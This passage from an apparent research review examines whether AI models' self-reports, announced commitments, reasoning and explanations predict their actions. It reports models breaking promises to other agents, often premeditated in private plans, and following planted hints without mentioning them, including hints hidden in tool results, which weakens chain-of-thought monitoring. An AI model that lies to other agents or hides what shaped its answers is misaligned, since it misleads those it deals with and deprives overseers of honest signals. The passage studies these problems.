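Better self-reports after training can also be misleading because the model may have started to behave more like other models. On the test of unequal treatment, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' behaviour and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, so part of the improvement came from Gemma acting more like them. The remaining gain of 0.29 didn't extend to its self-reports about exam accuracy or giving in to users.

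The researchers also trained four models in a similar way to Binder and colleagues, using 30,000 questions about single responses. Llama's accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 46 to 74 percent, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour on the other tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

The two studies' results may differ because they tested different kinds of prediction. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second letter of its next word may be able to begin working out the response internally and read off the letter. That would also explain why their models failed on longer responses, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations is different, because no single response contains it. A model might have to imagine dozens of conversations and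 count how often it gave in. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since neither study examined the models' internal workings.

The earlier study had already found a similar limit. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions were right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o's 76.5 percent. Llama had an advantage in predicting its own next few characters, but not in predicting this behaviour, which a user would care about more.

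### People forecasting themselves

People are also poor at forecasting their own behaviour, though for partly different reasons. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews laboratory studies in which people underestimated how long their tasks would take and overestimated how generously they would act. Observers were less optimistic, and more accurate about generosity and exam results. People tend to base forecasts about themselves on their plans, while observers give more weight to past behaviour.

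An outsider's view isn't always better. Chen and colleagues studied 6,150 questions that users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4 percent of the answers would be yes, but only 45.0 percent were. Prices for questions about outside events were off by only 0.9 points. On the first day of trading, observers lowered the prices for outside events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but lowered those for people's own goals by only 0.8 points.

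These observers could look up how a person's earlier goals had turned out, but often had little else to go on. The person knew how the work was going and could still decide to do it. On questions about themselves, people's bets accounted for 38 percent of the price movement towards the correct answer, compared with 9 percent for people who posted questions about outside events. Much of the 38 percent came in the last day, when they presumably knew whether they would succeed.

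A model forecasting its behaviour in a new conversation has no memory of its past behaviour and no work in progress to base the forecast on. An agent halfway through a task is more like a person partway through a draft due on Friday, because its context contains the work done so far. Blandfort and Pawar asked for forecasts only before a task began, so their results don't show whether an agent could predict its next steps better after starting the task.

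## Do models keep the promises they make to other agents?

A model that makes a promise to another agent can still choose whether to keep it, and it may gain from being believed. Researchers study such promises with games in which every player announces a move, sees the others' announcements, and then privately chooses a move, which can differ from the one it announced.

### One round of the Diner's Dilemma

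Five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and gives the person who eats it $10 worth of enjoyment, while a cheap one costs $2 and gives $5 worth. A diner's payoff is the enjoyment minus a fifth of the bill.

Suppose all five diners announce that they will order the cheap dish. If they all keep their word, the bill is $10 and each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If one of them orders the expensive dish instead, the bill rises to $16 and everyone pays $3.20. That diner gets 6.80 and the others get 1.80 each. If all five order the expensive dish, the bill is $40 and each gets 10 − 8 = 2.

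A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains 3.80 whatever the others order, because the switch adds 5 to their enjoyment and 1.20 to their share of the bill. It costs the other four diners 4.80 in total. A promise to order the cheap dish is therefore not self-committing, and every diner would like the others to believe their promise.

### Announcements assigned to the models

In a study published in April 2026, Shi and colleagues told nine models which move they had supposedly announced in six games, each played once. On average, the models then chose a different move in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Qwen3-30B did so least often (29.4 percent) and Gemini 3 Flash most often (68.2 percent).

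Half the games had two possible moves and half had six, so a model that ignored its assigned announcements would deviate from them 66.7 percent of the time, averaged across the games. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly that rate. The average deviation rate of 56.6 percent suggests that the announcements influenced most models, but not much.

The table shows who would have gained from the deviations if the other players had kept their word. The last column is a rough calculation from the paper's averages.

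| Kind of deviation | Rate when the game allowed it | Share of all deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win (helps the model without harming the group) | 73% | 52% |
| Selfish (helps the model, harms the group) | 38% | 28% |
| Altruistic (helps the group but not the model) | 28% | 5% |
| Sabotaging (helps neither) | 19% | 15% |

About half of the broken promises were harmless to the group, and some were promises that no sensible player would have made. In one scenario, three players share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. The model is told that it has announced two fish and that the others have announced four each. Keeping this promise would leave everyone with nothing. Taking one fish would save the lake but count as a broken promise.

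The prompts also gave the models the goal of maximising their own payout and did not mention any value in keeping promises. A model that kept a promise that reduced its payout would have gone against its instructions. The results are good evidence that an announcement alone does little to restrain a model with this goal, but an agent whose developer told it to honour agreements might behave differently.

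Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the short explanations that models gave for 20,428 deviations from their announced actions. In 54 percent of these explanations, the model either didn't mention its announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that it had done something different. In one case, GPT-5-nano announced that it would take one fish, took five, and discussed only the size of the catch and the risk of collapse in its explanation. The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking looks more like unreflective payoff-seeking than deliberate deception.

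That conclusion depends heavily on two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which failed to acknowledge the change in 85 and 89 percent of their deviations. Without them, the overall figure falls to 42 percent. Unacknowledged deviations were a majority for only four of the nine models. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, so a model may also have noticed the change without mentioning it. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B explained that it would keep its promise to take no fish but was recorded as taking five. The recorded move was the most common of five answers, so the explanation may have come from one of the other answers.

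### Promises the models chose

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (July 2026) let models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each combination of model and game 20 times. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan. The agents then announced their moves one at a time, seeing any earlier announcements, and finally chose their moves in private.

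In the El Farol Bar game, players who go to the bar get 10 if fewer than half the group goes and lose 5 otherwise, while those who stay home get 0. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice their own effort.

The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

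| Game | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 27% | 97% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | 37% | 49% | 99% |
| Fishing | 54% | 74% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 62% | 29% | 66% |
| Public goods | 20% | 26% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | 0% | 15% | 25% |

Across the six games, Claude's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent, GPT's from 15.3 to 96.7 percent and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent. Knowing which model an agent runs on is therefore little use without knowing the game. Llama was the most reliable in the fishing game and the least reliable in the other five.

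These results also test the April study's argument that a model that breaks promises assigned to it would probably break promises it chose itself. If so, models should break chosen promises at least as often as assigned ones. The fairest comparison uses the first round, when agents had no history with each other and their prompts didn't mention later rounds. The table compares groups of five agents, although the two studies used different versions of Claude (Sonnet 4.5, then Opus 4.6) and GPT (GPT-5, then GPT-5.2).

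| Game | Claude: assigned | Claude: chosen | GPT: assigned | GPT: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 40% | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Fishing | 57% | 95% | 78% | 86% |
| Public goods | 48% | 100% | 83% | 97% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 60% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| El Farol Bar | 90% | 39% | 50% | 46% |
| Weakest Link | 50% | 0% | 83% | 57% |

The argument holds in the first three games and fails in most of the rest. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5 kept every assigned announcement of "expensive" and broke every one of "cheap", so it broke exactly 50 percent overall. When GPT-5.2 could choose what to announce, it usually announced "cheap" and ordered the expensive dish, and the rate of broken announcements rose to 90 percent. In the Weakest Link game, the Claude agents announced an effort of 5 and then made that effort, although the earlier Claude model had broken half of the announcements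 it was assigned.

The difference between the games fits the theory of cheap talk. A diner or a fisher gains when others hold back, so each has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. But a player who intends to go to the bar wants the others to know, since that may keep them at home, and a player who won't volunteer has a similar reason to be open about it. This explanation is tentative because the model versions differed and there were only six games. It also seems at odds with Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, in which models made little strategic use of vagueness. The discrepancy may be partly because the July planning prompt had agents state separately what they would do and what they would say, which made lying an obvious option.

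### The private plan as a predictor

To find out whether agents had planned to break their promises, Shi and colleagues calculated a premeditation rate:

premeditation rate = (broken announcements that already differed from the private plan) / (all broken announcements)

If an agent plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one, its broken promise counts as premeditated. In the Diner's Dilemma, more than 96 percent of broken promises were premeditated for both GPT and Llama. The main exception was GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Only 4.5 percent of its broken promises there were premeditated, because it usually announced the move it had planned and then made a different one. The share was also below half for GPT in the El Farol Bar game, Llama in the fishing game and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

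In the same data, the plan predicted the final move better than the announcement did. Averaged over the 18 combinations of model and game, the plan matched the move about 86 percent of the time and the announcement about 51 percent. In the three games with only two possible moves, the figures were 82 and 37 percent. GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma was again an exception. Its announcement matched its move 71 percent of the time and its plan 54 percent.

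A developer who can read an agent's private plan can therefore usually predict its next move much better than the agents it is talking to can. However, the prompt for the final choice showed the agent its own plan again, including its reasons. Seeing the plan may have caused the move, much as a questionnaire about independent judgement made models less sycophantic. Hiding the plan before the final choice in half of the runs would show how much of the match between plan and move depends on this. The label "premeditated" describes only what the agent wrote, which may not accurately reflect how the model decided.

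### When is a promise broken?

Shi and colleagues count any difference between the announced move and the final one as commitment breaking, including changes that most people would excuse. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing, the others get 1 each if anyone volunteers, and everyone loses 5 if nobody does. An agent that offers to volunteer and then sees two similar offers may reasonably conclude that the group no longer needs it. Because the score compares only the announced and final moves, an agent that wrote "I'll volunteer unless someone else does" and then didn't volunteer would also be counted as breaking its commitment.

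Such changes can still do harm when everyone makes them. In the first round, about 98 of 100 Llama agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did, and every agent lost 5. About the same happened with the Claude agents, except that 60 in 100 made the offer. The payoffs cannot show whether an agent was reacting to the other offers or had never meant to volunteer.

A broken promise can also be good for the listener. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents almost always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned an average of 2.99 each, close to the maximum the group could share. GPT agents broke their promises nearly as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. In the El Farol Bar game, Llama agents also said they would go and then stayed home, which left the bar empty when two of them could have gone and earned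 10 each. The researchers don't explain why Llama announced a more selfish move than it made.

The commitment breaking rate is also a poor measure of whether an announcement helps a listener predict the move. Nearly every order by a Llama agent was the same, and so was nearly every announcement. A listener who had watched a few rounds could have forecast nearly all the orders, and hearing the announcements would have added almost nothing. An honest announcement can be just as uninformative. Claude's announcement in the Weakest Link game was always accurate, but a listener who knew that Claude always chose an effort of 5 didn't need it.

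### Ten rounds with the same players

After each round, the agents saw everyone's announcements, moves and payoffs. Each agent then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, which it saw again when planning the next round. Averaged over the three models and six games, agents broke 70 percent of their announcements in the first round, 50 percent in the second and 44 percent in the tenth.

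The average combines very different patterns across models and games. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude broke 100 percent of its promises in the first round, 6 percent in the second, and mostly between 12 and 28 percent after that. Llama's rate of broken promises in the Weakest Link game fell more gradually, from 72 to 10 percent. GPT broke 90 to 100 percent of its promises in every round of the Diner's Dilemma. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, its rate rose from 10 to 33 percent, and the researchers suggest it may have learned to rely on other volunteers.

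Agents that became more honest didn't necessarily become more cooperative. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Claude agents stopped promising to order the cheap dish, but they earned almost exactly 2.00 in every round, which is possible only if nearly all of them kept ordering the expensive one. In the public goods game, GPT and Claude both broke nearly all their promises at first and fewer than one in ten by the end. The payoffs imply that Claude's average contribution rose from nothing to about two of its five tokens, while GPT ended up contributing almost nothing, as it said it would.

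GPT's behaviour in the Diner's Dilemma is harder to explain, because its false promises no longer fooled anyone. The agents gave each other an average trust score of 1.17, where 1 meant that the other agent would definitely defect or lie. They still kept announcing that they would order the cheap dish, which resembles the babbling outcome in cheap talk theory. The agents could see one another's records but had no effective way to punish a lie, because the only punishment available was to order the expensive dish, and they were all doing that already.

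### Mixing models

The researchers also placed one or two agents running on one model in a group where the rest ran on another. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama did worse in both groups when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

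Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models interpret announcements. In their view, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and orders the cheap dish when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding.

The payoffs only partly fit this account. The agents split the bill equally, so their earnings differ only because of how often each orders the expensive dish. Judging by their earnings, the GPT and Claude agents almost always ordered it when Llama announced first. Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31 percent of rounds with GPT and 52 percent with Claude. But the GPT agents broke 79 percent of their announcements, so they must mostly have promised the cheap dish, while the Claude agents broke only 14 percent and must mostly have announced the expensive one. Llama therefore ordered the cheap dish more often with the agents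 that promised it less. It may have carried over some of its habit of ordering the cheap dish from groups made up only of Llama agents.

The results for pairs are also hard to interpret. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, the Llama agents reportedly earned 4.38 each and the GPT agents 1.53. The GPT agents would have had to order the cheap dish about 90 percent of the time to produce these earnings, although they never did so in groups of their own. The paper may have swapped the labels for this result.

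One agent can earn more than others without taking advantage of them. In the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent that played with four Llama agents and announced last earned 8.55 per round, while they earned almost nothing. The Llama agents were staying home anyway, so Claude could go to the empty bar without reducing their earnings.

When GPT and Claude agents played together, both kept ordering the expensive dish and earned 2.00. Such groups reportedly went from about 90 percent false announcements in the first round to none by the fourth, while trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0. This can't have happened in every mixed group, because four GPT agents playing with one Claude agent still broke 66 percent of their announcements over the ten rounds. Where it did happen, the agents trusted each other to order the dish they had announced, even though that dish left everyone worse off.

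### Reputation, mediators and contracts

An enforceable penalty could change what the diners do. Breaking a promise to order the cheap dish would no longer be worthwhile if the diner then had to pay the others more than 3.80. Shi and colleagues leave penalties for false announcements to future work, but other researchers have tested related arrangements.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in four games where each player gains by being selfish. They told six models to maximise their own points. The table shows the models' average payoff, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

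| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game with no additional rules | 7 |
| New partners each round, with records of their partners' past behaviour as well | 23 |
| New partners each round, with each partner's own recent moves visible | 32 |
| The same partner each round | 59 |
| A mediator that can play on the agents' behalf | 70 |
| Contracts that impose payments for particular moves | 80 |

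A mediator here is a program that acts for any agent that delegates its decision to it, following a rule everyone knows beforehand. For example, it might cooperate if all the agents delegate and act selfishly otherwise. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

Reputation helped least, partly because the models used it poorly. They usually punished partners that had just been selfish, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with those with no record. More information about a partner's past made the results worse. In theory, every arrangement except the single game can support full cooperation between rational players, so the differences between those arrangements reflect how these models behaved.

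The models in Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* games didn't announce their moves, so the results concern cooperation rather than honesty. A diner sharing the bill who says they will order the expensive dish, and then does, is being honest without cooperating. The paper is therefore only indirect evidence about whether reputation would make announcements more accurate.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a market with 18 agents worked better with a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade than with costly penalties or a court that checked complaints against a public record. In other experiments it describes, reasoning models often avoided joining an institution that could punish them, and took advantage of other players' contributions.

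Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied promises more directly. Two copies of a model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One started with the red chips and the other with the blue, so on many boards at least one needed help. A player could promise chips for some of its partner's later steps, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. Reaching the goal earned 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, so a player could gain by keeping chips it had promised.

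On average, the six models failed to hand over promised chips 32 percent of the time, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B. In the April study, Qwen3-30B had broken the fewest assigned promises of any model. Its much higher rate here supports the argument that the rate for assigned promises is a minimum, but only weakly, because the two tasks differ so much. No single rate seems to describe a model across tasks. Some of the failures may have been mistakes, because a player could run out of the chips it had promised.

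Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into code that transferred the promised chips automatically. If a player had run out of those chips, it scored zero immediately. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model read the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a step. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the coded contract and 46 percent with the ordinary-language one.

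The ordinary-language contracts covered as many steps as the coded ones, about 2.6 per game. The players needed four between them, so they usually had to make further deals. They proposed about half as many under ordinary-language contracts as under coded ones. When they turned down a deal under an ordinary-language contract, they cited the contract as a reason 94 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under a coded one. These percentages are rough because most of the models played each board only once, always against a copy of themselves.

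A coded contract removed the need to trust the partner for the steps it covered, because the software moved the chips regardless of what the partner would have chosen. This makes the payment reliable, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to keep a promise that software doesn't enforce. An agent dealing with a stranger can depend on such a contract only for the actions the software controls.

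## Do a model's reasoning and explanations show what it will do next?

In Shi and colleagues' games, an agent's private plan usually predicted its move better than its announcement did, but the agents named their intended moves outright in those plans. Most reasoning is longer and less direct, and a model may weigh several options over hundreds of words before it reaches a conclusion. A reader may then mispredict the action because the conclusion does not follow from the reasoning or because the action does not match the conclusion.

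### Reasoning, conclusions and actions at the poker table

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured these two problems separately by having models play Texas Hold'em. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands against copies of itself. At one of the four seats, the model had to reason step by step, write its decision (fold, check, call or raise) on a labelled line, and then give its action in a form the poker software could read.

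The action contradicted the labelled decision in only 0.7 percent of cases for Haiku, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek and 1.8 percent for Gemini. Wang also tried a cruder method, using a program to search the free text for the last phrase such as "should raise" or "best to call". This method found contradictions in 26.4 percent of cases for Haiku and 22.0 percent for Gemini, while DeepSeek's answers contained almost no free text to search. Most of the difference between the two methods comes from the program's mistakes. If a model decides to raise and then mentions calling once more as the weaker option, the program may record a decision to call.

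An earlier poker study, *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), used an AI judge to rate from 0 to 2 how well the reasoning supported the final action. A low score doesn't show whether the model drew the wrong conclusion or ignored the right one.

The decision and the action matched almost perfectly, but the model wrote them almost next to each other and could have simply repeated itself. The match is much weaker evidence about an agent that has to keep to a decision through a long task, or one that refuses in words and can still make the tool call. DeepSeek wrote the labelled line in only 62 percent of its responses, so Wang couldn't check the rest.

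To see whether Haiku's conclusions followed from its reasoning, Wang had it play another 150 hands and write down its chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule for choosing, and its decision in each. Pot odds are the number of chips a player must add to stay in, divided by the size of the pot after adding them. If a player must add 10 chips to a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.17. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

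Wang estimated the true chance of winning from 500 simulated deals and applied the same rule to that estimate. Haiku's action matched the action the rule gave in 62.1 percent of decisions. DeepSeek did the same exercise. The table breaks down the errors that Wang could classify, 653 for Haiku and 466 for DeepSeek.

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning misjudged by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
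| Rule misapplied to reasonable numbers | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close decision near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule, which required a raise, but then decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". Of its 218 misapplications, 217 were, like this one, more cautious than the rule. Wang argues that trouble with arithmetic would have produced mistakes in both directions, and attributes them instead to a habit of hedging. When the instructions told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and raise "even with a weak-looking hand", misapplications fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6 to 68.8 percent. Haiku could therefore apply the rule more often than it had, though nearly all the remaining misapplications were still cautious.

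The rule itself partly explains the one-sidedness. It requires a raise whenever staying in is free and the chance of winning is above 5 percent, and any departure from a required raise is cautious. The prompt also dictated the rule word for word. A competent player wouldn't raise with every such hand, so Haiku may have been overriding a crude instruction that it had to copy out.

The labelled decision clearly predicted Haiku's play better than the numbers and the rule did. A reader who saw only the numbers and the rule would have expected bolder play, and would have been wrong in about 11 percent of all decisions because Haiku misapplied the rule (3 percent for DeepSeek). But a reader who knew that Haiku leaned towards caution could have allowed for it.

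### Does the reasoning cause the action?

Okcu and colleagues could test this more directly in their text maze, because they knew the best move from every position and could change the model's reasoning. They used a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b.

The model often seemed to have correct information that it didn't use when choosing its moves. When the researchers asked about its surroundings in 33 positions connected with failures, it answered correctly about the neighbouring walls 94 percent of the time, and it was also right in all three of the collisions they examined closely. In a related maze, they trained a simple program on the model's internal activity. The program could identify the best move 96 percent of the time, but it could identify the move the model made only 45 percent of the time.

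Neither result proves that the model had the right belief in mind when it moved. Asking the model directly may prompt it to work out something it had not considered, and best moves are easier to learn than erratic ones because they follow from the position.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points, each time forcing the model to choose a move at once and to answer six questions about its surroundings. In one set of decisions, its preferred move changed 682 times between one sentence and the next, but the correctness of any answer changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct, so someone checking only whether the model had its facts right would have missed them.

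When the model was interrupted and forced to choose, its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the written reasoning stated a clear conclusion, the forced choice had almost always settled first, typically about 520 tokens earlier, so interrupting the model allowed an earlier forecast than waiting for it to state a decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that uses the term "performative" for reasoning that continues long after the model has fixed on an answer.

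Even so, the text could change the choice. In 396 tests, the researchers combined a position from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. When forced to choose, the model gave the move from the other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they had included, and the move it had originally made from that position 0.13 to 0.17.

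The researchers could change the model's move by inserting a single sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. When the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7, the model always switched to its second choice. It still switched 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the move in about 10 percent of cases.

These experiments are good evidence that reasoning text is one cause of what the model does, but they don't show that the text contains all the causes. The reasoning a model normally writes may reflect a preference formed earlier for some other reason. The transplanted text also described a different position, and the model may have relied on that description instead of the maze itself. The evidence comes from forced choices by one small model in a simple maze, and a larger model might detect that the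 reasoning didn't fit.

### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

An explanation that a model gives after a choice can't have caused that choice, but it may still help someone predict the next one. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim, so the user would expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation was misleading, even though the first answer was right.

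A fair test needs a comparison, because an observer could often guess the second answer from the first one alone. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test with two phases. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's new answer. The observer then predicts again after reading the explanation. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

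gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

share of possible gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

An observer who improves from 70 to 79 percent has gained 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30 percent.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues provide the best evidence that explanations help predict what a model will do next, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from real records and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The second question in each pair used a similar record that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age. Five models, most of them among the 18, acted as observers.

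Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible gain. No explanation could have made the observers fully accurate, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different attempts. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved 78 percent of the possible gain, compared with 36 percent from its explanations.

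Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains than the substitutes in all five model families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 models, whose own explanations produced 35.9 percent of the possible gain, compared with 31.7 percent for the substitutes. It was smallest for Gemma 3 (35.0 and 33.2 percent).

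The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, and the rest is roughly one percentage point of accuracy. A model could also have that advantage without observing itself. If it has learned to associate age with heart disease more strongly than other models do, age may influence its diagnosis and also appear in its explanation. This would fit with Karvonen and colleagues' results, which showed no advantage when models predicted the effects of changes to their own prompts. The source of the advantage doesn't matter to an observer who only wants a better forecast.

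Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve. Across all models, explanations gave only 6 percent of the possible gain on moral dilemmas, compared with 43 percent on diagnosing diabetes.

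Explanations may help people predict a model's answers much less than they help AI judges. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations of yes-or-no answers from three older models. On average, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 31 points and a stronger one by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. When 28 people did a similar test with GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which could be chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct guess. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly inferred from it what the model would conclude about police officers.

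Explanations may also be less useful for the behaviour people most want to understand. Karvonen and colleagues collected surprising responses to real prompts, such as a model replacing a user's data with a sine wave when it converted their code to another programming language, and trained models to explain them. The explanations helped weak observers predict what would happen if the prompt changed, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues' records contained a short list of details that might matter, whereas almost anything in a long prompt could have caused the sine wave.

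### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". They ask the question with and without the hint. If the model changes its answer to B when given the hint, the hint very probably caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

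*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and similar cues could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When hints had influenced the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

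Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three methods of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same cases, so small differences between models mean little.

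What an observer can detect also depends on which text they can see. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8 percent of them, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint. Someone who could read only the answer would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of all the cases.

Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026), Dhoot, Hao and Roe tested 11 models on science questions that each model could normally answer. All 11 chose a wrong answer more often when a simple hint pointed to it. GPT-5.5 followed a hint without mentioning it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was only 3 points. How often a model followed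 hints didn't predict how often it left them unmentioned. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but ranked in the middle of the group for not mentioning them.

An agent may pick up a hint from an email or a file instead of the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as their politics, and then a task where the model could take a side. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models were less likely to have written that they were tailoring the answer when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably reduce this difference.

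The hint may not have influenced some of those answers. Each task came with hints for two opposing sides, so a model that ignored them and took a side anyway would match the hint about half the time. The models matched it 43 to 58 percent of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out tasks where the model took a firm position without any hint, but the model could still take one on other attempts. Their comparison is good evidence that models mention information from tools less, but weaker evidence of how often that information changes an answer without being mentioned.

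### Why incomplete reasoning can still predict an action

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each include a professor's opinion. The opinion changes 30 of its answers, and the model acknowledges this in its reasoning for 10 of them. For the other 20, it gives a plausible scientific argument for the professor's answer and then chooses that answer. A reader who sees the reasoning before each answer can predict all 100 answers, because the reasoning always ends with the answer the model gives.

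Now the reader has to predict what the model would answer without the professor's opinion. The reader expects a different answer in the 10 cases where the model admitted the influence, and the same answer in the other 90. This is wrong for the 20 cases where the opinion changed the answer but the model didn't mention it, so accuracy falls to 80 percent. The reasoning predicts the model's next act very well in the same situation, but less well once the unmentioned cause is gone. An agent that chooses a supplier because of a remark in an email, but cites delivery times as its reason, would be predictable today and might choose differently next week without that remark.

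*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that a monitor could easily detect when an appeal to authority had changed an answer, even without the reasoning. A prompt that names an expert's choice and an answer that matches it are strong clues. Successful prediction is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning is complete.

The rest of a model's reasoning can be true even if it leaves out a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning is often just incomplete, because a model lacks room to write down everything that affects it. When the researchers sampled the reasoning more times, they were much more likely to find at least one mention of a professor's hint. The increase was close to zero for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, so lack of room is a less convincing explanation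 for those.

Training can make reasoning more complete. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answer to a changed version of the question. This raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of planted hints by 35 points, but it raised prediction accuracy on changed questions more generally by only 2 points. The training discouraged models from hiding that they had followed a hint, but not from following it. The improvement also didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer, so the models seem to have learned to report particular kinds of influence.

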